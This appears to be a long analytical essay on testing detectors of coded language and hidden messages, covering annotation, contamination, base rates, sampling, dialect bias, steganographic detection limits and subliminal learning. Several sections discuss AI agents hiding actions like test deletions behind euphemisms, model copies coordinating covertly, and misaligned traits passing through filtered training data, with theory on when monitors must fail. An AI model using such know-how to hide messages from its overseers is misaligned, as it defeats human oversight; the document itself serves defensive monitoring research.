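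Firoozfar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.852 between two annotators judging whether a post contained coded meaning. The annotators practised on 150 other posts, labelled all 2,000 independently, and then settled their differences by discussion. In the final labels, 44.8% of the posts were coded. If each annotator had marked about that share, chance agreement would have been 50.5%, so they must have agreed on roughly 93% of the posts and differed on about 150. That is good agreement for a task like this, as Carpenter and colleagues' two labellers reached a kappa of 0.69 on whether a tweet concerned opioids, and 0.56 when "unsure" counted as a separate answer.

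The correction for chance matters more when codes are rare. If two annotators each mark 1% of a log's entries as coded, they will agree on 98% of entries by chance. If they actually agree on 99%, their kappa is only about 0.49.

Kappa can't reveal a code that both annotators miss, because it counts their shared mistake as agreement. Suppose 20 of 100 messages are coded, and ten of the 20 use a word that neither annotator knows. Both annotators mark the other ten and nothing else. Their kappa is 1, although each has missed half of the coded messages. Against their labels, a detector that flags exactly the 20 coded messages will appear to have a precision of 50%, while one that misses the same ten as the annotators will get a perfect score. Artstein and Poesio note more generally that two observers of an event can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

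More annotators of the same kind won't fix this. Evidence from outside the text might, such as the recorded commands in an agent's log.

### Keeping the answers out of the test

Developers usually divide labelled texts at random, train a detector on one part and test it on the other. This makes the test too easy for coded language. If "unalive" occurs in 50 posts, a random division will put some of them on each side, and the detector only has to match a word from its training data. Developers can prevent this by keeping all posts with the same keyword on one side, as Firoozfar and colleagues did for their simple classifiers.

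Variants need the same care. Sasse and colleagues divided their dog whistles into known and hidden ones before adding alternative spellings and forms, so each variant stayed in the same group as its root. Otherwise a system that already had one form could have earned credit for "discovering" another. They also balanced the two groups by the number of words in each expression, because some methods can't find phrases.

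A division like this doesn't work for a language-model judge, whose training data may include the answers. Glossaries of dog whistles and drug slang are on the public web, and so are several of the test sets. Suppose a test has 100 coded terms, 80 of them from a glossary that the model has memorised. If the model recognises 90% of those and 40% of the others, it scores 80%. On new codes that no glossary lists yet, it would score closer to 40%.

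One can test a detector by comparing how well it handles terms from before and after its model's training cutoff, the date at which the model's training text ends. *KoAGE* (2026) made this kind of comparison with new Korean words. The effect of the cutoff depended on how much a word's form revealed about its meaning. Commercial models could define 19.5% of the newer words whose form made their meaning clear, but only 1.9% of those whose form gave little help. This suggests the models worked out the clearer words from their parts. For coded language, the comparison will be most informative for codes such as "420", which nobody can work out from their form.

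A drop in performance after the cutoff is evidence of memorisation, although new words may also be harder for other reasons. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems. *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop in models from four developers on mathematics and physics questions covering 26 months.

Another check tests whether a model recognises the wording of a test set. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) gives the model a sentence from the dataset and four versions with a few words changed. The model has to pick the original or answer that none of them is the original. A model that picks the original far more often than chance was probably trained on the dataset. But a model can pass this check and still have memorised a glossary, since a glossary can supply the meanings of terms without containing the test sentences.

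### Planted codes

Testers can keep a model from relying on memorised answers by inventing the code words. Carpenter and colleagues took 80 tweets about opioids that used slang such as "smack" or "blues", and 80 tweets that used the same words innocently. In both groups, they replaced these words with the names of Pokémon. Since the harmless tweets contained the names too, a model couldn't succeed by flagging every odd word.

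On the original tweets, the four models had F1 scores between 0.89 and 1.00. With the invented slang, their average recall was 59% and their average precision 98%. The models evidently relied partly on the original slang, but they could still identify more than half of the opioid tweets from context. A word list from the U.S. Drug Enforcement Administration found only 10% of those tweets. Because the invented slang also refers to Pokémon, the models may have mistaken some of the tweets for talk about games. A code word with no other meaning might give a different result.

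Developers can test a detector that monitors an AI agent's logs by planting coded entries in copies of real logs and counting how many it finds. If it finds 120 of 200, its recall on these entries is 60%. The test measures recall only for the kinds of code the testers thought of. If they all write euphemisms like "streamlined", the test won't show how the detector handles an agent that refers to a deletion only as "the Tuesday matter".

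### Minimal pairs

An overall score doesn't show which texts a detector gets wrong. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) contains 29 tests for hate speech detectors, made up of 3,728 short texts. The tests are based on a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Eighteen tests contain different kinds of hateful text. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones as closely as possible, such as "I love immigrants" to match "I hate immigrants".

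The table gives the share of texts that two commercial products of the time classified correctly in seven of the tests.

| Test | Correct answer | Google's Perspective | Two Hat's SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly stated hatred | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Implied contempt, such as saying a group belongs in a zoo | Hateful | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Letters replaced with numbers | Hateful | 68.2% | 16.2% |
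| Neutral statements that name a group | Harmless | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Quoting hate speech to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Saying that nobody in a group deserves to die | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |

SiftNinja did very well on some of the harmless texts, but only because it flagged hardly anything. Perspective caught nearly all of the openly hateful texts, but it also flagged most of the texts objecting to hatred, apparently because it reacted to the words they shared. Testing each detector on pairs of hateful and harmless texts revealed these problems, which either kind of text alone would have missed.

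Perspective scored 85% on implied contempt in HateCheck but did poorly on the implicitly hateful tweets that Wen and colleagues tested. These results are compatible because the HateCheck texts name their target openly and only imply the insult. A writer who also replaced the group's name with a code word would leave much less for the detector to find.

Röttger and colleagues included only texts that were clear by themselves, and at least four of five annotators confirmed the label of nearly every text they wrote. They left out humour and anything that depends on an earlier message. A test for coded meaning needs to put the same words in two contexts. For example, in one log "I streamlined the test suite" could follow a command that merges two duplicate tests, and in another it could follow a command that deletes a failing test. A detector that gives both entries the same score is ignoring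 the context, even if it performs well on average. Such pairs also have to be written separately for each language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents.

### What happens when codes are rare

Nearly half of the posts in Firoozfar and colleagues' benchmark were coded, partly because the researchers searched for likely terms. A company that screens its agents' logs might find one coded entry in a thousand. Precision depends heavily on this share, called prevalence, even if the detector stays exactly the same:

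precision = recall × prevalence ÷ (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. If a detector with 80% recall and a false positive rate of 5% is run on a million entries, it will flag about 80% of the entries it is meant to catch and about 5% of the harmless ones.

| | 1,000 entries coded (0.1%) | 448,000 entries coded (44.8%) |
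|---|---|---|
| Coded entries flagged | 800 | 358,400 |
| Harmless entries flagged | 49,950 | 27,600 |
| Precision | 1.6% | 92.9% |
| F1 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

A developer who saw only the benchmark would expect about one in 14 flags to be a false alarm. In the logs, 62 of every 63 flags would be false alarms. The developer wouldn't notice this from the accuracy, because the detector labels 95% of the entries correctly.

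The detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.08% for half of its flags to be correct at this prevalence. Some models can get near that on narrow tasks. Carpenter and colleagues collected 5,895 tweets containing "smack", of which 28 (0.5%) concerned opioids. GPT-5 found 25 of the 28 and wrongly flagged five others, for a false positive rate of 0.09% and a precision of 83%. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 27 but wrongly flagged 45, so its precision was 38%.

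These tweets all contained one known slang word with an easily recognised ordinary meaning, usually the act of hitting something. Judging arbitrary entries in a log is harder, and a false positive rate from one collection may not hold in another. It is safest to measure the rate on a sample of the texts that the detector will screen.

### Estimating what the detector missed

To estimate recall, reviewers need to know how many coded entries are among the unflagged ones. The usual measure is the elusion rate, which *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes as seeing most of its use in law:

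elusion rate = unflagged coded items ÷ all unflagged items

In the million log entries, the detector leaves 949,250 unflagged, including 200 coded ones. Suppose reviewers read a random 3,000 of the unflagged entries and find nothing coded. A small elusion rate (the share of unflagged entries that are coded) could easily produce this result, so it doesn't show that the detector missed nothing. If the rate is *e*, the chance of finding nothing in *n* random entries is about (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *e* is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 3,000 entries, the reviewers can be 95% confident only that the elusion rate is below about 0.1%.

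If 0.1% of the 949,250 unflagged entries are coded, the detector missed 949. If it found 800, its recall is 46%. The true recall in this example is 80%, but the sample doesn't distinguish between the two, because even with 200 misses among the unflagged entries, a sample of 3,000 will contain none of them slightly more than half the time. To show with the same confidence that recall is at least 75%, the reviewers would have to read about 10,700 unflagged entries and again find no coded ones.

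An elusion rate is therefore of little use until converted to recall. A detector that flagged nothing would have an elusion rate of 0.1% in these logs but a recall of zero.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every coded entry they read. If they recognise only half, finding none in a sample of 3,000 is consistent with twice as many misses, about 1,900, and a recall of 30%.

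Lawyers use elusion tests when a lawsuit requires them to hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read in full. Software ranks or selects documents, and the lawyers then read a random sample of the rest to decide whether they can stop looking. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. In the log example, two percentage points would be about 19,000 of the unflagged entries. Finding nothing relevant in a sample of 2,399 would give a tighter limit, but recall could still be as low as 40%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that such margins of error only restate the sample size. It also criticises the idea that only new software needs testing, while keyword searches and human review are exempt because they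 always have been.

Reviewers can bias the result without meaning to. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of legal search specialists, lists the bias that arises when reviewers know that every document in the sample was originally judged irrelevant. Carpenter and colleagues avoided this by mixing flagged and unflagged tweets at random and hiding the models' answers from the labeller.

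Their data also show how much the unflagged items can affect recall. Too many tweets contained "lean" to label them all, so the labeller read every tweet that GPT-4 had flagged, called unsure or failed to process, but only 2.25% of those it had called unrelated to opioids. Among the labelled tweets, GPT-4 had flagged 199 of the 236 about opioids, a recall of 84%, and the published F1 uses this count. But seven of the 37 misses came from the 2.25% sample, so each stands for about 44 tweets, and together they represent about 311 misses. Adding the other 30 gives a recall of 199 ÷ 540, or about 37%. Because this estimate scales up only seven tweets, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 56%. Labelling everything would probably change the results for "lean" a lot, though Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge only that it might change their results "slightly".

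### Looking where the misses are likely to be

Reviewers who sample at random waste most of their time on ordinary entries. They can instead sample more heavily where they expect misses, as Blair and Maron did with legal documents. For example, they could draw more from the entries that scored just below the detector's cut-off, or that came within minutes of a file deletion.

Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged entries look suspicious. Reviewers read 1,000 of them and find seven coded ones, then read 2,000 of the remaining 929,250 unflagged entries and find none. They have to estimate the misses in each group separately. Seven in 1,000 suggests 140 misses among the 20,000 suspicious entries. If they pooled the samples, they would apply a rate of seven in 3,000 to the whole log and estimate over 2,200 misses, which is far too many.

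Targeting gave them seven real examples to learn from, probably more than a purely random sample of the same size would have. But by the rule of three, the other 929,250 entries could still contain as many as nearly 1,400 misses.

Overlap between detectors offers another estimate. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) adapts a method for estimating the size of a population from repeated partial counts. In its basic form, the estimated number of items that every search missed is:

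missed items ≈ (items found exactly once)² ÷ (2 × items found exactly twice)

If several detectors search the same log, and 40 coded entries turn up in exactly one search and 20 in exactly two, the estimated number of missed entries is 40² ÷ (2 × 20) = 40. The method works best when every item has a fair chance of turning up. A code that none of the detectors recognizes has almost no chance of turning up, so the estimate is likely to be too low for coded meaning. METR's coverage check was stronger in this respect because it compared two separate records.

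### Who bears the cost of false alarms

A false positive rate of 5% is an average, and the errors may fall more heavily on some writers than on others. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of the harmless texts by a tenth of the writers and 4.4% of those by everyone else, the average is still about 5%.

The best-documented case is African American English. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that features of the dialect were associated with toxicity in hate speech datasets, and that models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, cites this alongside another 2019 study that found a similar bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. The labels were part of the problem. A 2022 study cited in the same review found that annotators who scored higher on a scale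 of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Annotators who share such beliefs could agree closely with each other, so a high kappa does not show that their labels are unbiased.

Newer evidence suggests that the problem persists. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that a widely used toxicity classifier scored text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as text in standard American English. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. Their accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for texts in the dialect, and they often scored the mainstream version higher. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which language models described African Americans fairly positively when a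 prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. So leaving out any mention of race won't make a judge neutral.

None of these studies tested detectors of coded meaning, but such detectors give particular reason for concern because dialects use some ordinary words in senses that outsiders don't know, and discovery software searches for words used this way. A word with unusual neighbours may be a code or just part of how one community talks.

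Reclaimed slurs cause a similar difficulty. Chance and colleagues found that Perspective's scores matched their annotators' judgements poorly. For two of the three slurs, the scores were closer to the judgements annotators made when they imagined an author from outside the group. Perspective scores the text without any information about who wrote it. According to the review, another study found that Perspective rated the accounts of a significant number of prominent drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

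A detector can also identify coded language correctly and still lead to the wrong action. Someone may write "unalive" so that a filter won't remove a post about losing a brother. Removing that post would be wrong even though the flag is correct. Carpenter and colleagues support using their method to track drug trends in a population but strongly oppose using it to profile individuals, because any post may be untrue.

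A test should therefore include harmless texts by the people most likely to be harmed by the detector's mistakes, and report the false positive rate for each group. In an agent's log, this matters mainly for users' prompts, because a false alarm about a prompt can lead to a user losing their account, while one about the agent's own text only takes some of a reviewer's time.

### Automatic action or human review?

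The case for automatic action is mostly about volume and speed. At one minute each, a reviewer would need about 846 hours to read the 50,750 flags in the log example. An agent deleting files would finish long before then. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a comment by a group that campaigns against online antisemitism, argues that language models could enforce policies at scale and leave people free for the harder cases. People also aren't a perfect standard, as the tweet about Actavis shows.

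CyberWell nevertheless lists coded language among the things that models may misinterpret, and wants human oversight. A model can miss a code or find one that isn't there. In the TikTok study, the expert agreed with the human majority on 88.3% of the items but with a language model on only 75.8%. The model took some ambiguous comments to refer to immigrants, while the expert thought the reference was unclear. In *Uncovering Coded Antisemitism Online Takes Both Human Expertise and AI Automation* (Homeland Security News Wire), researchers at American University combine AI with close reading by people.

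How to divide the work depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a detector gives each item a probability *p* of being coded. Acting on a harmless item has one cost, and failing to act on a coded item has another. Acting makes sense when the expected cost of leaving the item alone is higher:

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranged, this gives the threshold:

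*p* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a coded entry is 100 times as bad as having a person read a harmless one, a reviewer should see any entry with more than about a 1% probability of being coded. If wrongly suspending someone's account is nine times as bad as missing a coded post, automatic suspension should require a probability above 90%. People would then review the items between 1% and 90%. If the classifier's probabilities were accurate, O'Brien and colleagues' cut-off of 0.0105 for removing training documents implies that they treated a miss as roughly 94 times as bad as a false alarm.

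Often they aren't, and prevalence is a common reason. A detector whose probabilities are right for a collection with 44.8% coded items will be far too confident in a log with 0.1%. To correct this, a developer can convert the probability to odds, the chance that an item is coded divided by the chance that it isn't, and then adjust for the difference:

true odds = reported odds × (odds in the log ÷ odds in the benchmark)

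A reported probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The odds that an item is coded are 1 to 999 in the log and 448 to 552 in the benchmark, so the entry's true odds are 9 × 0.00100 ÷ 0.812, or about 0.011. This gives the entry a 1.1% chance of being coded, which barely qualifies it for human review. A developer who automatically suspended users at a reported 90% would almost always punish the wrong people. A true probability of 90% would require a reported one of about 99.99%. This adjustment assumes that coded and harmless items look the same in both collections, so a labelled sample from the log is still more reliable.

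How much harm each kind of mistake does is a matter of judgement, and the people who set the threshold are seldom the ones harmed. Ghimire argues that a seemingly neutral threshold turns a biased score into discrimination, because it catches more harmless posts from the group whose scores are inflated. The harm also depends on whether somebody can undo the action. Pausing an agent until a person has read its last few commands might do a twentieth as much harm as letting a destructive command through, which would justify an automatic pause once the true probability of a destructive command reaches about 5%. But deleting a user's account on the same evidence would be wrong 19 times out of 20.

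## Are there codes that no reading of the text can reveal?

Testing a detector requires someone to know which texts are coded, but sometimes nobody can tell from the text alone, however well they know the language or the people. Suppose Anna's colleagues agree over lunch that "Has anyone seen the stapler?" will mean that her cake has arrived. One of them sends the message once, in a chat where people often ask about lost things. Someone reading the chat couldn't detect the code, because the message would look the same if somebody had lost a stapler.

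Other codes are only hard to read. The words around "420" show that it has a coded meaning, and Pig Latin looks odd, so better software or a better-informed reader might work out what they mean. Neither would help with the message about the stapler. But if the colleagues kept asking about the stapler while it sat in plain view, that message would start to look odd too.

### A limit on every detector

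Researchers who study hidden messages often start from a story that Gustavus Simmons published in 1983 and that *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis* (Böhme, 2010) retells. Two prisoners plan an escape by letter, and a warden reads everything they write. The warden only needs to decide whether a letter contains a hidden message, not to understand it.

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin treated this decision as a hypothesis test. The warden has a text and two possible explanations for it: either it is ordinary, or it carries a message. How well anyone can choose between them depends on how much the two kinds of text differ statistically. Cachin measured the difference by relative entropy:

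relative entropy = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability of text *x* among ordinary texts, Q(x) is its probability among texts that carry a message, and Σ sums over all possible texts. The result is in bits and is zero if P and Q are identical.

Suppose an employee ends half of her ordinary emails with "Regards" and half with "Best wishes". In emails that carry a hidden message, "Regards" appears 68% of the time, and nothing else differs. The relative entropy is

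0.5 × log₂(0.50 ÷ 0.68) + 0.5 × log₂(0.50 ÷ 0.32) ≈ −0.22 + 0.32 = 0.10 bits

A detector turns each text into one of two verdicts, flagged or not flagged. Because it has only the text to go on, its verdicts can't differ more between the two kinds of text than the texts themselves do. If α is its false-alarm rate, β is the share of message-bearing texts it misses, and *e* is the relative entropy of the texts, then

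α × log₂(α ÷ (1 − β)) + (1 − α) × log₂((1 − α) ÷ β) ≤ *e*

The left side is the relative entropy of the verdicts, in the form Böhme gives. For a detector that never raises a false alarm, α is zero and the left side shrinks to log₂(1 ÷ β). The miss rate therefore has a lower limit:

β ≥ 2^(−*e*)

With *e* = 0.1, this is 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, so the detector misses at least 93% of the message-bearing emails. If it is allowed false alarms on 5% of the ordinary emails, it still misses at least about 83%. These limits apply to any detector that is given one email at a time and nothing else, including a language model far better than today's.

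The stapler message is the extreme case. If the question is just as likely on a day with a cake as on a day without one, *e* is zero, and a detector that never raises a false alarm misses every coded use. A detector that flags 5% of the innocent questions also catches only 5% of the coded ones, which is no better than flagging at random.

### Why a long record can help

The relative entropies of independent messages add up. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) uses this rule to bound how well an observer can detect signals hidden in noise. If each email has a relative entropy of 0.1 bits, a hundred emails have 10 bits in total, and the lower limit on the miss rate falls from 93% for one email to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%, for the hundred together.

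The formula gives only a lower bound on the miss rate, so even the best possible detector may miss more than 0.1%. In the email example, the employee could end any number of ordinary emails with any mixture of the two phrases. A detector that must never raise a false alarm can therefore never flag her, so its miss rate is 100% however many emails it reads.

A reviewer can do much better if some errors are acceptable. About 50 of 100 ordinary emails will end with "Regards", compared with about 68 of 100 that carry hidden messages. A reviewer who flags every sender with 59 or more such endings will wrongly flag about 4% of innocent senders and miss about 2% of those sending hidden messages. With 500 emails from each sender, a suitable cut-off brings both error rates below 0.01%.

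In *The Study of Security in Steganography Based on K-L Divergence*, Song, Kong and You criticise Cachin's definition of security partly because the relative entropy of a single message leaves out sample size. Sample size greatly affects whether an observer can detect anything.

The email example is also an easy case for the reviewer, who knows both percentages in advance and can assume that every email from a guilty sender carries a message. *Steganographer Identification* (2019), which deals mainly with images, covers senders who hide data in only some items. If only one email in ten carried a message, the expected number of "Regards" in 100 emails would be 51.8 instead of 50, and chance alone often moves the count by five.

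### Pooling tweets by the same user

Wilson, Blunsom and Ker (2015) tried pooling on real text in *Detection of Steganographic Techniques on Twitter*. They targeted their own system, CoverTweet, which hides one to four bits in a tweet by replacing some words and phrases with similar ones. Human judges in an earlier study couldn't tell the altered tweets from the originals.

The researchers used software to alter 1,000 tweets from each of 1,000 Twitter users. They also made a smaller, harder set of 100 tweets from each of ten users, for which a person chose the most fluent version of each altered tweet. They trained a classifier on some users and tested it on others, so it couldn't succeed by learning one person's style.

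The classifier judged each user from 203 measurements of each tweet, including word lengths, counts of common words and the probability a language model assigned to the wording. For each measurement, it received the average, variance, highest value and lowest value over a batch of the user's tweets. A small but constant change in someone's writing shows up in the average, even if it is invisible in any one tweet. The variance can reveal less consistent changes, and the extremes can reveal an occasional clumsy substitution.

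The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random altered item above a random ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5. With one hidden bit per tweet, the AUC for single tweets was 0.551 when software had chosen the wording and 0.509 when a person had. For batches of 100 software-altered tweets by the same user, it rose to 0.963.

Detection was harder when people chose the wording, but still possible. With four bits per tweet and batches of 100, the classifier was wrong about 21% of the time on the human-checked set. That figure is rough because the set had only ten users.

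The classifier had the advantage of learning from tweets altered by the same method it was looking for, and some of its best measurements came from the list of paraphrases that CoverTweet used. When the researchers trained it on the software-altered tweets and tested it on the human-checked ones, it didn't work reliably, and larger batches made it worse. Pooling tweets can strengthen a wrong conclusion if the detector has learned the wrong differences.

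A reviewer of an AI agent's log would probably have less help than this, because perhaps nobody knows what method to look for. But the log could contain thousands of messages by the same model, and the developer can generate as much ordinary text as it likes for comparison. The error rates from Twitter don't show how much those advantages would help.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also affect a model in ways that nobody reading it would expect. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, then had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing any output that referred to the trait, they trained a second model, the student, on the rest. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) report in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that the student then named the owl as its favourite animal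 48 percentage points more often than before.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a typical version of the experiment. The teacher and the student are the same model, except that the teacher has an instruction to love a particular animal. The student trains on 10,000 filtered answers and then replies to 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" When the answers are numbers, the filter can reject everything except three-digit numbers and the commas between them.

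More worrying traits can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues also trained teachers to behave badly in general, and the students picked up the bad behaviour from these teachers' number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues also tested whether ordinary sentences could carry a preference. They asked a teacher, a small OpenAI model with a preference for an animal, to paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals faithfully. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a keyword screen removed words connected with the preferred animal. To separate the effect of the teacher's preference from the effect of training itself, they compared each student with one trained on paraphrases by a teacher with no preference.

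| Teacher's favourite | Increase, unrelated sentences | Increase, sentences criticising the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 points | 12.8 points |
| Owl | 3.6 points (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 points | Not tested |

In the last column, the teacher paraphrased sentences such as one calling dolphins vicious bullies. The student trained on these paraphrases developed a preference for dolphins almost as strong as that of a student trained on text about software updates.

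The researchers found very little when they inspected the paraphrases. A different model checked a sample of the paraphrases on unrelated subjects and rejected about 2%, with no consistent shift in meaning. The word "wave" occurred five times in the dolphin lover's 10,000 paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, but always where the original sentence required it. When the researchers checked paraphrases of sentences criticising dolphins, they found that seven (0.3%) softened or reversed the criticism. They didn't have people systematically rate the paraphrases, so they can't rule out subtler differences.

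### Why subliminal learning is not a euphemism

Training the student to imitate the teacher's number sequences adjusts its weights, and the same adjustments happen to change its answers about animals. Unlike a euphemism, the sequences have no intended reader and don't mean "owl" to anyone. Nobody instructs the teacher to send a message, and the student doesn't decode one. A better judge or a longer glossary can't help, because the sequences have no second meaning to find. Someone could use the effect deliberately to corrupt a model, but even then they wouldn't intend any reader to understand the data.

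The data must still contain a statistical trace of the trait, because training on it has a different effect from training on a neutral teacher's data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues that located this trace. The trait passes through the few places where the teacher's preference changes which token it would write next, and it stops passing if the training ignores those places. Finding them requires running the teacher both with and without its preference, which someone who has only the numbers can't do.

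### When the effect appears

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that subliminal learning is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that the original attempts to pass a trait between different models mostly failed. Draganov and colleagues later succeeded using natural-language answers to a wide range of questions. But Gisler and colleagues point out that the filtered text in that experiment still had associations with the trait, which a careful reader might have noticed.

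The training method also matters. Many developers adapt a model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. Nief and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before training, 8.9% of Qwen's answers mentioned a wolf. Afterwards, 1% did at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

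Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also find that subliminal learning is usually absent when all the weights can change. But they could bring it back by adding explicit penalties to the training, so LoRA isn't the only cause. They think anything that pushes the student towards a simple solution may help the trait pass to it. More training data also strengthened the effect, so a developer can't count on diluting it by adding more of the same data.

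Even a student that has the trait may not show it. At rank 8, this table gives the share of answers that mention a wolf, by the system prompt used in training and in the test. One prompt told the model that it was Qwen, another told it that it was ChatGPT, and the third was empty.

| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
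| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The result is highest in each column when the two prompts match. The ChatGPT prompt seems to raise the wolf result a little by itself, since students trained under other prompts also reached 18% or 19% with it.

Nief and colleagues call the effect fragile, which is fair for the open models they tested. But the strongest results came from OpenAI's models. Outsiders can train these only through a service whose methods are undisclosed, so they can't check whether the same limits apply. All of these experiments also used fine-tuning, a short round of further training, so they don't show what happens when AI-written text enters the much larger main stage of training.

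### Evidence from outside the text

When the text alone can't reveal a code, a reviewer needs other records, starting with provenance, meaning where the text came from. A filter that reads training documents can't tell that a list of numbers came from a model that prefers owls, but a developer who knows which model wrote the numbers can ask that model about its preferences. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the teacher as safeguards that may still work. The record should also name the teacher's starting model, because data from a model related to the student carries more risk. These safeguards don't help with AI text that somebody has copied onto a web page without a label.

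For messages, a reviewer can use records of who sent what to whom and what the recipients did next. Suppose three of Anna's colleagues go to the kitchen within five minutes of the stapler message, and such a trip happens in one of every 20 five-minute periods. After a single message, coincidence is a reasonable explanation. If a trip followed each of four separate messages, the probability of that happening by chance would be (1 ÷ 20)⁴, or 1 in 160,000, provided the trips are otherwise independent. But a reviewer who had checked 160,000 phrases for such a pattern should expect to find about one by chance. The reviewer should therefore have some other clue that led to the phrase, or confirm the pattern on messages not yet examined.

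A complete log may also contain the agreement that set up the code, because AI agents usually have to make such agreements in text, while people can make them in unrecorded conversation. Copies of the same model may be an exception, since METR's investigators suspected that they could understand one another without agreeing on anything first.

Developers can also test a suspicious message by experiment, which is rarely possible with people. They can restart the agents in a closed test environment, withhold the message from half of the recipients, and compare what the two groups do. If only the agents that received a question about a stapler then open a restricted file, the question evidently had some effect, though a reviewer would still have to work out why. Developers may need to repeat the experiment many times, because the same agent can behave differently each time.

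For training data, the corresponding check is to test the finished model's behaviour. Gisler and colleagues collected 10,000 answers from each student, enough to detect a change of two or three percentage points, but they knew they were looking for a favourite animal. A developer who doesn't know what trait the data might carry has to ask about many things, under the conditions the model met in training. In the wolf experiment, anyone who tested the ChatGPT-trained student only under the Qwen prompt would have found it mentioning wolves in 0.9% of its answers, down from 8.9% before training, and would have had no reason to suspect that the rate was 97.9% under the prompt used in training.
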